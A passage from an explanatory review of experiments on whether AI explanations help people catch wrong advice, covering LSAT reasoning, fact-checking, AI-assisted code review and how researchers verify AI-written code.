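How harmful this persuasion is depends on how often the adviser is right. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 58% to 66%, because people who are too sceptical of a good adviser benefit from persuasion. But Theta's wrong answers would have been harder to catch, and even with explanations people would have scored well below the 80% they could have reached by always agreeing.

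These explanations gave reasons to believe an answer was correct and were not presented as descriptions of how the model reached it. Written reasons that were more faithful to the model might therefore be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The strongest argument for explanations is that they can make advice easier to check. Suppose a tool's advice is wrong 20% of the time and following wrong advice wastes two hours of a programmer's time. The expected loss from not checking is 24 minutes, so a 40-minute check isn't worth doing. If an explanation cuts the check to five minutes, it is worth doing every time. On this view, people who follow bad advice are often sensibly saving effort. Raees and Papangelis describe research of this kind, which found that people rely less on wrong advice when a correct answer matters more to them, as with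 an email to their boss.

An attribution such as "deep nesting" barely reduces the work of checking a prediction, because the reviewer still has to read the code to find out whether it contains a bug. A link to the evidence or a chain of reasoning can greatly reduce that work.

Cohen and colleagues got the most impressive result for explanations in their third experiment. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of them. The third column shows how often students answered correctly when the advice was wrong.

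| What students saw with the advice | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's explanations did better both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, which persuasion alone can't explain. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. One likely reason is that the question and the explanation were both text, so students could compare each step of the argument with the passage. The visual puzzles required translating words back into shapes.

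Easier checking can't be the whole reason, though, because the experts' explanations were also text and helped much less. Each group had only 20 students. The visual and verbal experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not explain all of the difference between their results. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong advice. One is probably a copying mistake, so it is less certain that the improvement in correcting wrong advice was significant. The 24-point gain in accuracy is still too large to dismiss.

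Results from Kim and colleagues also suggest that checkable information helps. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, so some of the benefit may have come from those who did and some from people becoming suspicious when no sources appeared.

People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier. But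 it makes sense that readers can use an explanation to catch an error if the error is visible in it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking even easier. They asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers and put two short documents with the evidence for each claim one click away on the same screen. Participants could accept the AI's verdict or ask for more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of how certain the AI was, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

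Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. With the evidence easily available, explanations didn't mislead people or help them catch errors. But only 55% and 57% of people in the two groups with explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without. This could mean that explanations save time without making decisions worse, or that people treat a summary as a substitute for the evidence. Warren and colleagues gave everyone access to the evidence, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped.

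The timing of an explanation may also matter. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons to accept the AI's advice when their trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also made them less likely to accept wrong advice. But these interventions depended on people rating their trust after every case, and attempts to predict those ratings from people's behaviour were not accurate enough. People also learned the right answer after each case, which seldom happens so quickly at work.

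### An experiment on code review

Most of these experiments used puzzles, quiz questions or short factual claims. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) studied code review, which is closer to programmers' work. In a code review, a programmer reads someone else's proposed change and decides whether to accept it. The team had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, review nine real proposals, each changing fewer than 55 lines, from a public collection of Python algorithms.

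The 34 participants all knew Python, and about half worked as software developers. Each reviewed three proposals at each of three levels of explanation:

- With no explanation, they saw only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject the change.
- With brief explanations, they also saw a list of comments on matters such as naming, error handling and efficiency.
- With full explanations, they saw all of this plus highlighted pieces of code. Hovering over one brought up the evidence for a comment and how it had affected the recommendation.

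After each set of three, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system.

| Explanation | Trust (1 to 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 67% | 164 seconds |
| Brief | 3.77 | 89% | 148 seconds |
| Full | 3.99 | 77% | 166 seconds |

Participants trusted the AI most when it gave full explanations but agreed with it most when the explanations were brief. Gao and colleagues suggest that full explanations look more credible but also give a reviewer more to object to. The written answers fit this idea, since everyone who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning in them had seen a full explanation. One participant decided against the AI's recommendation after noticing that the AI's argument seemed to contradict it.

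However, the results don't establish this pattern. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences were significant: people trusted the system more with full explanations than with none, and they agreed with it more with brief explanations than with none. The differences between full and brief explanations could be due to chance, as could the differences in time.

Even the brief comments averaged 320 words, and the full explanations added another 473. At 240 words a minute, reading it all would take more than three minutes, longer than the average participant spent on the whole review, including reading the code and writing down a reason. Many participants can't have read everything, so the experiment partly measured how people react to the sight of a detailed explanation.

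The experiment's biggest limitation is that the AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so a participant who agreed every time without reading anything would have scored 100%. The experiment measured *a* in the formula for the reviewer's accuracy (the share of right advice that people follow), but could not measure *b* (the share of wrong advice that they follow). It therefore can't show whether explanations help programmers catch a bad review.

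This also makes the disagreements hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues write that people who overrule the AI after reading a full explanation may be making more informed decisions, but every one of those decisions was wrong by the study's own standard. That standard may be too strict, since maintainers can reject a good change for reasons unrelated to the code, such as having already accepted a similar one.

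The trust questionnaire has a similar problem, because a higher score isn't necessarily better. Agreeing with the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time" raises the score, but nobody should agree with that about a language model.

A programming error also paired some proposals with certain levels of explanation more often than intended, so part of the difference between the levels may come from the proposals. Gao and colleagues recommend a follow-up experiment that combines each level of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations. Until someone runs it, their results are better evidence about what makes an AI reviewer persuasive than about what makes code review more accurate.

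### How programmers check an assistant's code

Outside experiments, programmers can check an AI assistant's work however they like. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. In mid-2025, each researcher described one recent task they had used an AI tool for, most often ChatGPT, and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable.

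| How they checked the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
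| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

The researchers counted only the checks that people stated outright, and each person could mention several. The true shares are probably higher, because someone who looked at a plot, for example, must also have run the code. The figures describe scientists, who often work alone on short scripts. Professional software teams are more likely to have automatic tests and a second reviewer.

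Very few of these programmers used an explanation. They mostly ran the code, which takes little effort and catches crashes but not wrong answers. Scientists are particularly likely to miss such errors because they often don't know in advance what the right answer looks like.

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how people had checked the output and how confident they were that they could evaluate it. That confidence was more closely related to their faith in the tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than their own ability, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) cites an earlier finding that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

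An explanation could help these programmers most by pointing to something they can check in seconds. Suppose an assistant writes a script that combines two tables of patient records and, without warning, drops every patient who is missing from one of them. The script runs, and the plot looks normal. A paragraph about why this is a standard way to combine tables would only make the script more convincing. A note that the step cut the number of patients from 1,400 to 1,188 would give the researcher a number to compare with the original tables.
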